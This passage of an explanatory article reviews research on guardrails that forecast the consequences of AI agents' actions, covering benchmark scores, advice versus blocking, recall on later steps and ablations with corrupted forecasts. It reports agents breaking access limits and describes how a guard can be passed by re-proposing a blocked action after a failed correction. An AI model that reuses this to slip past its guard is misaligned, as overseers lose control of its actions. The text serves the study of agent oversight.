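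With SeerGuard's untrained base model as the guard, the Qwen agent carried out 14% of the high-risk tasks, almost the same as with SeerGuard itself, but refused 29% of the low-risk tasks instead of 17%. Most of the protection therefore came from having a second model check each action. Both versions seem to have predicted consequences as part of the check, so the comparison doesn't show how well a guard would work without prediction.

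Another result suggests that predicting a screen and judging its risk are different skills. A model trained only to predict phone screens answered 71.4% of questions about the next screen correctly, slightly more than its base model's 70.2%. But it was worse at identifying dangerous recorded sessions, with an F1 score (which penalizes both missed risks and false alarms) of 0.594, against the base model's 0.667. SeerGuard's model, which also learned from examples of harm, did better than both models on both tests, scoring 76.2% and 0.723.

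### Advice and blocking

The three groups measured how safe the agent was with the guardrail switched on. Zhao and colleagues separated the steps in between, starting with how much control the forecast has over the agent. They compared three settings:

- **No prediction.** The agent acts on its own judgement.
- **Advice.** The agent can ask the world model about an action and is free to ignore the answer.
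- **Blocking.** The guard checks each eligible action, and a blocked action doesn't run until the agent has revised it and the revision passes.

The forecasts follow SafePred's format. Zhao and colleagues tested four policy models, each serving as its own world model, in two environments. In HarnessAudit, agents carry out digital workflows by calling tools, with limits on which tools, files and information they may use. IS-Bench simulates household chores, such as cleaning an electric fan.

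The table gives the HarnessAudit scores out of 100. Safety measures how well the agent stayed within its limits, and completion measures how much of the task it achieved.

| Policy model | Safety: none | Safety: advice | Safety: blocking | Completion: none | Completion: advice | Completion: blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
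| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

Advice made two models slightly safer and two slightly less safe. Blocking raised the safety of all four by 2.7 to 10.1 points, but three of them completed less of their tasks. Some of the smaller differences are probably noise, because the same Qwen agent scored 76.8, 78.8 and 77.4 in three sets of runs without a guard.

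The agents asked for advice in only 25% to 47% of HarnessAudit runs. When they did, they changed their next action about nine times in ten, but the change turned an unsafe action into a safe one in at most 20% of cases, and never for GPT-5.6 Terra.

On household tasks, blocking mostly didn't help. The next table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent reached the goal, and the percentage in which it demonstrably did so safely.

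| Policy model | Goal reached: none | Goal reached: blocking | Reached safely: none | Reached safely: blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 77.6 | 77.6 | 23.0 | 22.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 96.2 | 92.6 | 20.4 | 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 98.7 | 94.2 | 28.3 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 97.5 | 94.0 | 27.5 | 26.0 |

Only Gemini became clearly safer. It improved the least of the four models on digital workflows and the most on household tasks, so results in one environment are a poor predictor of results in the other.

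Changing the world model didn't remove the trade-off either. With Qwen3.5-27B as the agent and Gemini 3.7 Flash or DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the predictor, advice lowered safety by about five or six points, while blocking raised it by about three or four and slightly lowered completion.

Blocking also uses many more tokens. On digital workflows, the average task used about 135,000 tokens without prediction, 288,000 with advice and 850,000 with blocking, or 6.3 times as many as without prediction. On household tasks, blocking used 3.2 times as many. Developers could reduce this by checking only purchases, deletions and submissions, but they would first need a reliable way to recognize these actions.

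### Missing risks several steps ahead

Zhao and colleagues also tested the forecasts alone, using recorded sessions and seven prediction models. Each model judged whether the proposed action would break a rule and whether later actions would, up to six actions in HarnessAudit and three in IS-Bench.

High overall accuracy can hide poor recall (the share of risky actions that the model catches), because most actions are harmless. If 10 of 100 actions break a rule and the model flags three of those and no harmless ones, it is still 93% accurate.

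For several models, recall fell sharply beyond the first action while accuracy stayed fairly stable. In some cases, recall later recovered. The trained world model Qwen-AgentWorld kept comparatively stable recall when it judged a future step directly. Models could also simulate the steps in between, which gave Qwen3.5-27B higher accuracy but lower recall when it looked six actions ahead with the full rules.

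The test of later steps is hard partly because the model has to predict what the agent will do. Guarding a purchase is easier because the guard checks again before each click, so it mainly needs to be right about the next action. Recall on later steps matters when an early step does the damage, as in the Python example, or when the guard is supposed to stop the agent before it types personal details into a form.

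### Foresight or a forced pause?

A guardrail might make an agent safer because its forecasts are right, or simply because it interrupts the agent. In *SEAM*, asking agents whether to proceed or stop prevented some harmful confirmations, even without a forecast.

Zhao and colleagues tested this by damaging the forecasts in the blocking setting. In four versions they deleted the explanation, replaced it with unrelated text, garbled its key words, or filled it with empty phrases. In the fifth they reversed the forecast, so the guard blocked actions the world model rated safe and allowed those it rated risky. They also replaced the forecast with the actual result of running the action in a separate sandbox. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-27B on HarnessAudit.

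| What the guard used | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result from a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The agent was safer with an irrelevant explanation than with the real one. Zhao and colleagues conclude that better safety doesn't have to come from the content of the prediction. This is true of the explanation, but the first four versions kept the world model's original verdict on whether the action was risky, so the guard still blocked the actions that the forecast had flagged. Removing the explanation also lowered completion by 10.5 points, probably because the agent no longer knew what to change.

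Reversing the guard's forecast changed its verdict and produced the highest safety score in the table, a perfect 100 with Gemini 3.7 Flash. But the agent completed almost nothing, with a completion score of 4.7, so it had little opportunity to break a rule. High safety scores in these tests can therefore reflect inactivity and need to be read alongside completion scores.

Zhao and colleagues didn't report testing a guard that blocks actions at random, as often as the real one does, and asks for a revision in the same way. If random blocking raised Qwen's safety from 76.8 to about 84, the interruption would explain most of the gain. If safety stayed near 77, the forecasts would explain it.

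GLM-5.3-Flash, like Qwen, scored higher on safety when the explanation was missing, unrelated or garbled. Gemini's safety and completion both fell in those conditions, so it apparently did use the explanation's content. Gemini also gained the most from the sandbox, which raised its safety from 72.2 with normal forecasts to 82.4 and slightly raised its completion. Qwen and GLM gained nothing. A more accurate world model could therefore make some agents considerably safer and have no effect on others.

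Violations remained even in the sandbox results, because each test covered one action in a longer session. Recorded cases show other ways a forecast can fail to help. One agent was about to submit a compliance report and consulted the world model because the filing was irreversible. The model forecast zero risk, and the agent took this as permission and filed the report. The benchmark's evaluator then found that the session had broken an access rule.

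In a household case, the guard stopped an agent from pouring water beside a live power strip and suggested switching the strip off first, but the simulated strip had no switch. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model rated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, and the guard allowed it, although nothing had become safer. An agent that proposes "Place order" again after a suggested correction fails might get past the guard in the same way.

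### Why the published results disagree

In both the positive results and the diagnostic study, a guard that can block actions usually reduces rule-breaking. The findings conflict on how reliable this reduction is and how much the agent loses in return, probably because the tests differ in several ways.

A guard's performance depends partly on the rules it is given. Chen and colleagues took SafePred's rules for each benchmark from the paper that introduced it, so the guard had the rules it would be tested on. On household tasks, Zhao and colleagues gave their predictors general guidance or rules derived from other examples, and accuracy often stayed high while recall was weak. Shoppers don't write down every rule they care about, so a guard for purchases would often lack a complete set of rules too.

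Whether safety conflicts with finishing the task also depends on the kind of danger. On WASP, an agent that ignores a planted instruction is safer and returns to its real task, so safety and completion rise together. In the diagnostic study's workflows, the forbidden action may be the quickest way to finish. Purchases can fit either pattern. Refusing to pay a fraudulent payee protects the user and has no drawback, but querying every legitimate order makes the assistant slower.

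SafePred also did much worse when other researchers tested it. Lin and colleagues ran it on four sets of recorded sessions, where it flagged between 15% and 38% of the dangerous sessions and raised false alarms on between 1% and 44% of the safe ones. These numbers call for some caution because Lin and colleagues were comparing SafePred with their own method. The favourable results call for the same caution, since the developers of SafePred, SeerGuard and DreamGuard each ran the tests that their own system won. Zhao and colleagues had no guardrail of their own to promote, which makes their mixed findings a more credible guide to the overall picture.

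Neither of their environments is a live website. The HarnessAudit cases they describe include consequential actions such as group reservations, public complaints and official filings, but the agent takes them by calling tools with names like "submit_compliance_report". The world model can predict most of what will happen from the tool's name and arguments. On a web page, it has to infer from the surrounding text whether "Continue" opens another form or charges the card, so forecasts there may well be less reliable.
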